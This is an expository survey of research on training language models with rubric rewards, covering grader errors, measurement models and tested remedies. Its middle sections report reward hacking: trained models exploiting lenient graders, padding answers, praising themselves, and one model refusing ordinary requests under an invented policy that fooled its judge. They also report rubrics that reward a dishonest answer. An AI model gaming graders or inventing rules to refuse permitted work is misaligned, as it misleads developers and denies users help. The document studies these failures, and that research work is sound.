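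A developer can make criteria more specific by showing the rubric writer actual failures. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tests this on 130,000 requests that people made to chatbots. Four small models first answer each request, with varying success. A larger model reads the answers, lists every way an answer could fail, and turns the list into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. The larger model later grades each new answer 25 times on each question and averages the scores. If a program can check a question exactly, such as whether a word appears, the program's result counts for half of that question's score.

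The researchers used the weighted averages to choose a preferred and a rejected answer to each request, and trained a Qwen model on these pairs instead of using GRPO. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. With checklists that the larger model wrote from the request alone, the share rose only to 72.8%. This supports the suggestion that models write poor pitfalls when they have to guess what will go wrong.

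The paper's title overstates the case for checklists. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered the FollowBench score to 69.5%, but it gave better results than checklists on two tests of general conversation. On one of these, AlpacaEval, the model trained with Skywork won 44.8% of comparisons, while the model trained with checklists won 36.2%. Checklists seem better for training a model to do everything the user asked, while a reward model may be better for training it to write replies people like. Skywork also predicted preferences more accurately than the checklists did on a standard benchmark, even though training with it gave worse results on FollowBench.

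Rubrics can also come from documents that the trained model never sees. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. After training, Llama-3.1-8B earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics and also improved on four reasoning tests unrelated to the documents. Those tests have answer keys, so the improvement can't be due to a lenient grader.

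A vague question limits what any writer can put in a rubric. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should design questions and rubrics together, whereas they have treated the questions as fixed. If developers simply make a question narrower, the new version may refer to something invented, so every answer fails and the model learns nothing. The researchers, mostly at Amazon, instead use key points from a stronger model to turn the question into a scenario.

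A developer could add to a question that the user, who takes warfarin, is 72 and had a stomach bleed last year. A criterion could then require the reply to explain why that bleed makes ibuprofen especially risky. HealthBench physicians disagreed more often about questions that lacked context, so adding facts might also make grades more consistent. But a model trained only on complete scenarios gets no practice in asking for missing information.

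Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 5.5 points on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, over a model trained only to imitate example answers. That comparison measures the effect of the whole method, so it doesn't show how much rewriting the questions contributed.

A developer can also put more effort into the rubrics than into the questions. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used thousands of rubrics to train a model for writing and other open-ended tasks. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale reports that they used over 10,000 rubrics for only about 5,000 training examples, and that the model gained 5.2 percentage points on humanities-focused tests. According to the newsletter, the rubrics also let the developers control style, making the writing sound less like an AI's.

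### An expert test of rubric-trained research plans

Most of these studies used a model to grade the results. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, which nobody could test by running every experiment. They used human experts as well as a model to grade the plans.

One model extracted a research goal, a reference plan and 15 candidate criteria from a published paper, and a second model kept the ten best criteria. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, was given only the goal and wrote plans for it. A frozen copy of the same model graded those plans using the criteria and the reference plan. The copy was no more capable than the trained model was at the start, but checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a plan.

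The grader also had seven general guidelines, such as that a plan should be specific, justified and economical. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of these guidelines. The reward was the share of criteria that passed, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or didn't follow the required format. Without the word limit, training had made the plans much longer.

The test involved 25 machine-learning experts and 100 research goals. For each goal, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original model. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments, and its plans scored 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original's. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original's for 2. This split adds little to the 70% figure, because if each expert independently preferred the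 trained model's plan 70% of the time, all three would choose it for about 34 goals and reject it for about 3.

The experts' answers to narrower questions show what the model had learned.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Predicted to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Investigates the question more soundly | 72.5% |
| Makes clearer what to do | 43.7% |
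| Is more feasible | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans covered more but were harder to carry out. The criteria listed features that a plan must have, so adding a feature could earn credit. Only the guideline on economy discouraged unnecessary steps, and Goel and colleagues found that the grader was bad at judging whether plans followed it.

The experts considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan. But when three frontier models compared the plans following the experts' instructions, their majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only .297. Grading of individual plans was therefore unreliable even with good criteria, although the average over many plans was still in the right direction.

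Goel and colleagues also trained a smaller model with parts of the method missing. The full method raised the share of criteria met, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share was 20.9% with only the general guidelines and 19.8% with only the paper's criteria. The guidelines were much more useful here than the generic criteria in the medical study, perhaps because Goel and colleagues based them on known faults in model-written research ideas. Training the model to imitate the reference plans lowered its score to 3.4%. It copied their style, even starting with the same word, but met fewer of the stated requirements.

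### Rubrics in released models

In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe traces the use of written criteria in training to two safety methods, Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment. In both, a model applies a written list of principles or rules to produce training data or to judge answers. Developers can change the rules by editing the list instead of collecting new human preferences. Such a list covers many questions, whereas Gunjal and colleagues write a new rubric for each question.

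According to Goel and colleagues, the developers of Kimi, a family of Chinese models, used question-specific rubrics to improve writing. Employees of Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft have published research on rubric rewards, but mostly with small open models, and it isn't evidence of how those companies train their products. These accounts don't show how much of any leading model's training depends on rubrics, or how often the graders used in that training are wrong.

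### Adding points is a measurement choice

A weighted sum assumes that a criterion deserves the same number of points whatever the quality of the answers. Test designers often make a different assumption, which Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, applied to training. In item response theory, each test question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Yazdani and colleagues treat each criterion as a test question:

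P(answer meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Here z is the quality of the answer, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, aⱼ is its discrimination, and Φ is the normal-curve function from Thurstone's formula. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The Rasch equation is similar but gives every criterion the same discrimination.

The table gives the chance that a weak, a middling and a strong reply meet three invented criteria.

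| Criterion | Weak (z = −2) | Middling (z = 0) | Strong (z = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (a = 1, b = −1) | 16% | 84% | 99.9% |
| Hard (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |
| Low discrimination (a = 0.25, b = 0) | 31% | 50% | 69% |

The easy criterion separates weak replies from middling ones but hardly separates middling from strong. The hard one does the reverse, and the third does little to separate replies at any level. So the best weights depend on how good the replies are, and Yazdani and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights is ideal at every level of quality if the criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination. The sum also loses information during training, because criteria that every reply meets, or every reply fails, can't affect the advantages. In their data, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every reply in a group, so in a rubric with eight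 criteria, only two to four would distinguish one reply from another.

Their method finds the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, with a slight pull towards the average, and uses it as the reward. Suppose three criteria carry equal points and discriminate equally well, but have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. A reply that misses only the hardest criterion and one that misses only the easiest both get two thirds of the points. If quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the method gives the first reply .34 and the second .25, because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of low quality. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and the software updates the network as the trained model improves.

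Training Qwen3.5-4B with this reward instead of the weighted sum raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points across four sets of medical, scientific and general questions. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues trained each model once per condition, so the gain may not be repeatable. The median reply was also 11% to 48% shorter on average, depending on the model.

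The clearer benefit is faster training, because the software doesn't have to judge every criterion. It can judge a few, estimate the quality of the replies, and then choose the criterion that would reveal the most about them. A model trained with half of the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the full weighted sum. Each training step on the medical and science questions took 24% to 29% less time than with full judging.

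The method assumes that all the criteria reflect a single quality. A rubric that rewards both brevity and completeness breaks this assumption, since meeting one makes it harder to meet the other. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) assumes instead that a rubric covers several capabilities. It groups the criteria by capability and tries to preserve the gains in each one. It reports improvements of up to 7.4 points on science questions.

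An important criterion can also have low discrimination. A doctor would consider it a serious mistake for a reply to tell the reader to stop warfarin. But if otherwise good replies make this mistake almost as often as poor ones, the criterion has low discrimination and the method gives it little influence. A developer who wants to forbid the mistake needs to give the criterion fixed points or add a separate rule.

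The two kinds of reward also respond differently to a grader's errors. Yazdani and colleagues deliberately altered some verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with the original ones. When the errors affected only some of the criteria, the item response method stayed closer to the original advantages than a simple count of criteria met. When the grader was lenient towards long replies, the simple count stayed slightly closer. A plausible reason is that such leniency raises many of a long reply's verdicts together, and the item response method, which estimates a single quality from all the verdicts, then scores the reply as better than it is.

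## What models learn when trained against a rubric

A rubric reward can be wrong for two reasons. The grader may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. Even a perfect grader would fix only the first problem.

In the rubric for the reader taking warfarin, the criterion with the most weight was naming the bleeding risk. A grader is wrong to give credit for that criterion if the reply says only that the two drugs "can interact".

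Now suppose a reply meets all four criteria: it names the risk (1.0), suggests paracetamol (0.7), recommends calling the doctor (0.3) and doesn't tell the reader to stop warfarin (0.9). It then adds three paragraphs about joint health and says that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe. That is twice the usual maximum and could cause fatal liver damage. A grader that makes no mistakes would still give this reply

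(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 1.00

A short, accurate reply that only fails to mention the clinician gets .90, so GRPO would favour the dangerous reply over it. Sadler's argument about incomplete criteria implies that replies like the dangerous one exist for almost any rubric, and training can make them common.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. People now usually quote this observation, known as Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

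Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of this for model graders. They write the grader's score as

score = Q + B + e

Q is the real quality of the answer, B is the credit from the grader's biases, and e is random error. B can also include undeserved credit from an incomplete rubric. Reward hacking occurs when training raises average B while average Q stays flat or falls.

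During training, the true quality of a model's answers often rises before it falls. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty rubrics, cites a 2023 study that used the score from a "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. Optimizing against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered that score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rubrics. Every 20 training steps, its researchers scored the model's answers with both the training grader and a stronger model from a different family. The training grader's scores kept improving, while the stronger model's scores rose and then fell. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger model's scores ended 22 points below their peak.

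A falling score from a second grader is a good warning sign of hacking, but someone still has to find out what changed in the answers, because the grader's bias can also lower the score. If the stronger model is biased against long answers and training makes the answers longer, its scores will keep falling. The researchers argue that the fall must be hacking because a biased grader would shift the whole curve by a constant instead of bending it, but that doesn't always hold, since the effect of the bias can grow during training.

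### Wrong credit under a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured grader failure and rubric failure separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own automatically generated rubric. In each field they trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers by the same rubrics but didn't affect training. Any gap between the grader's scores and the panel's therefore comes from the grader, not the rubric.

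Before training, the researchers compared candidate graders with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the original model.

| Grader | Field | Agrees with panel | Credits a criterion the panel rejects | Rejects a criterion the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
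| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the last two columns are shares of all verdicts, not the conditional rates a and b in the formula J = 1 − a − b. The paper nevertheless calls them false-positive and false-negative rates, and Gupta and Joshi repeat the weak grader's figures without qualification.

To convert the published figures, a reader needs to know what share of the criteria the answers really met. The original model met roughly 30% of the medical criteria by weight. If 30% of the verdicts should have been favourable, GPT-4o-mini marked 15% of the unmet criteria as met (10.3/70) and 23% of the met criteria as unmet (6.8/30). J is then about .63, whereas putting the published figures straight into the formula would give .83.

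To follow the errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they had the model answer the same 300 test questions and found the criteria that the training grader credited now but hadn't credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

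Suppose the grader newly credits a warfarin reply with naming the bleeding risk (weight 1.0), offering an alternative (0.7) and recommending a clinician (0.3). If all three panel members reject the first credit and two reject the second, the rate of wrong credit is 1.0/2.0, or 50%. The second doesn't count as wrong because one panel member accepted it. Since only unanimous rejections count, the researchers regard their rates as lower bounds.

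With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For versions of Qwen with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak grader, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

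Even a grader that errs at random will credit some criteria at one checkpoint that it denied at the previous one, so a rate of 15% or even 39% doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the grader. An increase in the rate is better evidence, although part of it could come from real improvements becoming rarer while the errors stayed constant.

Other scores also suggest that the model was exploiting the weak grader. In medicine, the weak grader's reward kept rising, but the panel's reward rose from .25 to .38 around step 250, then fell to .36 by step 450. On HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded answers by physicians' criteria, the same model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply about 20%. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score. Each result comes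 from a single training run.

The two graders differed only slightly in how well they agreed with human experts. On answers from older models, GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 against medical experts was .763 and GPT-OSS-120B's was .802, about as high as the panel members' own scores. It would have been hard to predict from this gap, measured on a fixed set of answers, that one grader's wrong credits would grow so much more than the other's during training.

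### Three kinds of wrong credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each one, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The warfarin examples here are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the bleeding risk and the reason for it, and the reply gives only the risk |
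| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires advice against ibuprofen, and the reply only says that other painkillers exist |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion requires a warning about bleeding in the gut, and the reply mentions an upset stomach |

The grader's most common specific error, at 32.9% of the total, was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. It did this even though it had been explicitly instructed to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part.

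GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in about seven times as many cases as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect basic limitations of grading by rubric, not weaknesses of one model. They may be right, but they told GPT-5.4 to describe every failure by its structure, without mentioning its content. That instruction would make errors from different graders and fields look more alike.

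In all three errors, the grader gives an answer credit for coming close to a requirement. A trained model can exploit this on almost any question by briefly mentioning many relevant topics without making the claims the criteria require.

### The rubric's winner can be the worse answer

The strong grader removed most of the growth in wrong credit, so if the rubrics were sound, the model trained with it should have been better than the original. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on 500 medical questions. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without the rubrics.

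The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. In the comparison across all four runs, training with the weak grader lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with the strong grader lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. These judges did not find the trained model's answers better than the original's in either field, even with the strong grader.

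### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail, had 8.6%. A rubric writer who can list the facts a good answer should include still can't list every way an answer might mislead.

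During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Length also raised the scores of BABEL's meaningless essays, but much of the text the model added was relevant, and some of it was true.

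The researchers compared each question's answers at different points in training. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of .53), make more factual claims (.44) and contain more false ones (.20). The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed with the number of criteria met (−.01). The answers therefore seem to have contained more false claims because they made more claims overall.

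All of this fits the explanation, but the evidence is correlational. Length, disclaimers, claims and errors all increased over the same training run, and any of them could have changed for another reason. For example, a model with seven billion parameters may make more errors in longer answers because its medical knowledge is limited. Training another model on the same questions with more weight on absence criteria would test the explanation directly, but the researchers leave this for future work.

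They also point to the weaker effect on HealthBench, where presence criteria have only 76.1% of the weight. On HealthBench questions, the judges without rubrics lowered their overall rating by only 0.24 points. But HealthBench's criteria can't explain this smaller drop, because the model didn't train on them and those judges didn't see them. The difference more likely comes from the questions.

### Are judges without a rubric a sound standard?

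The claim that the trained model became worse relies on the judges without rubrics, and they weren't neutral. Their instructions listed the same qualities as the table and required them to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. So they had no question-specific rubric, but they had a general one that penalized what the training had produced. With instructions that put completeness first, the result might well have been closer.

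The scale for factual correctness also counts errors instead of measuring the proportion of claims that are wrong. An answer with one or two incorrect claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. A model that writes twice as much with the same accuracy can lose points. That seems the right choice for medical advice, since a reader can act on any false claim, but it means the scores for factual correctness and conciseness aren't independent.

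Human experts had checked the panel's verdicts on single criteria, but not its choice between two whole answers. Model graders matched experts less well on such choices in GDPval and in the study of research plans by Goel and colleagues. The experts who compared those plans mostly preferred the rubric-trained model, although its training also included a word limit and general guidelines. Until doctors compare the two sets of medical answers, the 78.4% shows only that two reasonable ways of grading disagree, and we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

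### A stronger judge that was fooled too

Training can also produce answers that deceive the judge a developer uses to detect deception. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the medical study, as the gold standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, then used these small judges to train three other models on general requests. Some of the judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

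Every model trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually showed severe reward hacking. Most received the maximum score from the judge used in training while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. The largest had 14 billion parameters. Giving it a rubric for each request raised its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from .878 to .897 (Krippendorff's alpha), but the models trained with it still hacked the reward.

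A Llama model trained with a reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests. It invented a policy that forbade the request, then added text that praised the refusal as correct. The researchers inspected about 100 of its answers, and all of them used this strategy. The reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem because models trained with them also received higher and higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B, with a sudden improvement after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

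GPT-OSS-120B gave these refusals high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different requests, where GPT-4.1 chooses between two answers. In creative writing, the Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The other two trained models scored lower on the benchmark. Both judges date from 2025, and current models may be harder to fool.

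The agreement statistics would have misled a developer here. The reasoning judge that trained the Llama model had an alpha of .859 with GPT-OSS-120B. The 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason had a higher alpha, both with and without a rubric. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave far higher scores to the model trained by the reasoning judge, and those scores were false.

A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges picked up GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses by learning from its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those examples, models trained against those judges fooled only the training judge. A second judge that shares the training judge's errors is therefore a poor check for hacking, because the same tricks work on both.

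Mahmoud and colleagues don't report invented policies, even though they trained a model with GPT-OSS-120B itself. Their runs were shorter, and their grader scored responses against specific criteria. A refusal can't easily meet a criterion such as explaining why ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. Specific criteria may therefore offer some protection against invented policies, but neither study tested that directly.

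### Which biases a model finds first

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a grader's biases, so it is hard to tell when a model begins to exploit one. Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL and added a known bias to it. One judge scores each answer by its rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The model is trained on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately. The bonus is certainly undeserved, though the first judge's score can also be wrong.

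One study trained Qwen3-4B with four kinds of bonus: for using certain words, for a tone that includes blessings, for praising its own answer, and for a particular format. Each was tested on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs but not in the other two, probably because answers with the rewarded feature were too rare for training to reinforce.

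For each of the six, the researchers calculated an odds ratio to measure how closely the feature went with successful answers during the first 60 steps. The ratio divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. The last column gives the score on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

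| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

On both tasks, the model found a feature sooner if it was more common in good answers. This makes sense, because early training reinforces good answers along with whatever else they contain. With only three features per task, the order would match on both by chance one time in 36, but the pattern also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

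After that, features seem to have spread faster when they were easier for the model to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B could write in the rewarded format only 66% of the time, but it could produce each of the other features at least 95% of the time. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly.

The grader bias that the model exploited last did the most damage. Without any bonus, training raised the instruction score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, both scores ended well below where they started. Self-praise was more common in bad answers from the start, so training for that bonus may have pulled the model away from good ones. If this holds more generally, a short trial run would mostly reveal a grader's less harmful biases. Neither self-praise run had shown any hacking by step 400.

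### Rubrics that reward a false answer

Rubrics are particularly likely to fail when the evidence doesn't support any answer to the question, because the rubric writer may assume that it does. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 such tasks. Each has a small set of documents and a question that calls for a firmer conclusion than the documents allow. A separate certificate lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims the evidence doesn't support.

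One task requires a single probability, to one decimal place, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The task's documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so an honest answer has to say that no probability can be derived. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric for the task that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials exist. This reasoning confuses missing evidence with evidence of no effect. Following the rubric, the grader gave 100 out of 100 to an answer with this figure and 36 to the honest answer.

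In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the designed answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checks the designed answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

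Across 150 tasks, this happened with 8% of Opus 5's rubrics and 26% of GPT-5.4-mini's, with nine other models in between. Among three Claude models, rubrics failed 52% to 60% of the time for questions with insufficient evidence, but never for questions with a false premise.

On 45 of the hardest tasks, Qin and colleagues also tried a generic rubric that rewards decisive, well-cited answers and penalizes hedging. It failed on 64% of them, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed at least as often. A possible reason is that an attacker can see from a specific criterion, such as "state the probability", exactly which unsupported claim to make. Specific criteria helped in the medical training by Gunjal and colleagues because they contained correct facts, but a specific criterion that contains a false assumption can be worse than a vague one.

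Rubrics written from the certificates failed on none of the 45 tasks, so a rubric doesn't have to fail on them. But the same certificates determined which answers counted as dishonest, so that result isn't an independent check.

The percentages depend heavily on which model does the final check. With the answers and scores for one set of 45 rubrics held fixed, the failure rate was 33% when Opus 5 was the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6. The other two models also flagged every answer that Opus 5 flagged, which suggests that some failures are clear and many are disputable. The ivermectin answer is a clear failure, but nobody can say with confidence how common such cases are.

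No model was trained on these rubrics, and the attacker had instructions to ignore honesty. In a smaller experiment on 18 of the hard tasks, Qin and colleagues had a model write five ordinary answers for each task without seeing the rubric, then selected the answer the rubric scored highest. On the 13 tasks where at least one of the five was honest, the selected answer was always honest. Over all 18 tasks, the selected answer violated the certificate 28% of the time, compared with 44% for an answer chosen at random.

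The same kind of rubric can favour honest answers among those a model normally writes and still give full marks to a dishonest answer written to exploit it. Training starts with the model's normal answers and changes them in whatever direction raises the reward. A rubric could therefore make a model more honest at first and less honest later. Selecting from five answers is too weak a test to show whether, or how soon, this would happen.

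## Corrections that have been tested

Researchers have tested remedies for most of these failures, nearly all in 2026 and on small open models. Each remedy works on one kind of error.

### Two graders instead of one

The choice of grader can matter as much as the decision to train. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately with each of five graders, all using the same medical rubrics. The trained models scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench, compared with 25.7% before training. Switching from the worst grader to the best added 4.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.9 points gained by training with the worst one.

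Averaging two graders' scores, which might be expected to cancel their quirks, did worse than using the better grader alone. Liu and colleagues then made two changes. One gives more weight to a confident grader. When a language model writes a score from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each digit, and the software uses these probabilities to compute an average score and a variance V. The grader's weight is 1/(1 + V). Suppose one grader is certain of a 4, and another is split evenly between 1 and 5. The first has a weight of 1, and the second, with an average of 3 and a variance of 4, has a weight of 0.2. The reward is therefore (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2, or 3.83, while a plain average would be 3.5.

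The other change ignores answers on which the graders strongly disagree. In medicine, the cutoff was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. The software replaces such an answer's reward with the average reward of the rest of its group. The answer then has an advantage of zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely.

| Graders | Method | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Alone | 29.6% |
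| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Alone | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Alone | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, ignoring disagreements | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted, ignoring disagreements | 36.4% |

Ignoring disagreements seems to account for most of the gain, but only one of the four cutoffs tested on medical conversations helped. On a sample of 1,000 test conversations, the model scored 31.4% with no answers ignored, 27.3% with 2% ignored, 33.0% with 5%, 30.1% with 9% and 25.1% with 14%. There is no clear reason why ignoring 2% of answers would lower the score by four points when ignoring 5% raises it by more than one, so much of this is probably chance variation between training runs. The researchers also chose the medical cutoff using conversations from the test. For science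 questions, they chose the cutoff using separate questions and trained each model five times. There, the method beat the best single grader by 0.6 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

GPT-4o-mini both trained the best medical model and graded the test. This overlap probably doesn't explain why the method ranked first, because GLM-5.3-Flash, a grader from another company, also ranked it first.

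Ignoring disagreements between graders can discard the verdict that matters. Suppose two graders score eight replies to the reader on warfarin. Both give seven of the replies a 4. The eighth tells the reader to skip a day's warfarin. One grader misses the danger and gives it a 5, while the other gives it a 1. With a plain average, the dangerous reply gets a 3 and an advantage of −2.65. If the software ignores the disagreement, all eight replies have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

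Disagreement between graders also can't reveal an error that both make. In these experiments, GPT-OSS-120B and other graders rewarded length. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, 97% of the model's answers reached the test's limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before. A length penalty targets this error directly. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose from 29.6% to 31.4%. Because the test cut off long answers, the higher score doesn't prove that the shorter answers were better, but they evidently weren't much worse.

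### Credit for content that isn't there

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

To measure how often this happens, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and left the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave the credit 93.1% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 95.0%. So the required content made some difference, but most of the credit didn't depend on it.

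In MetaRubric, the grader gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction is whether the answer meets the criterion, coverage is whether the required content is present, and support is whether the evidence backs it up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

A lenient grader might give 0.9 for satisfaction to a reply that says only that ibuprofen and warfarin "can interact". If the reply gets 0.2 for coverage because it never mentions bleeding, its credit is 0.2. A reply that names the wrong risk could have high coverage and still get little credit. The method also caps the total by how well the evidence supports the whole answer, which should lower the reward for a complete reply that ends with a false claim.

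The same model gives all three scores, so one mistake could raise them together. As a separate check for open-ended tasks, a very small model reads the answer and takes a multiple-choice quiz on the facts the answer should contain. The quiz includes only questions that the small model can't get right without reading the answer.

Fan and Yoon also train on pairs of questions that differ in one fact, each with its own rubric. In the warfarin case, the second question could come from someone who takes no blood thinner. A stock warning about bleeding on warfarin would earn credit on only one of them, so the model has to use the facts it is given.

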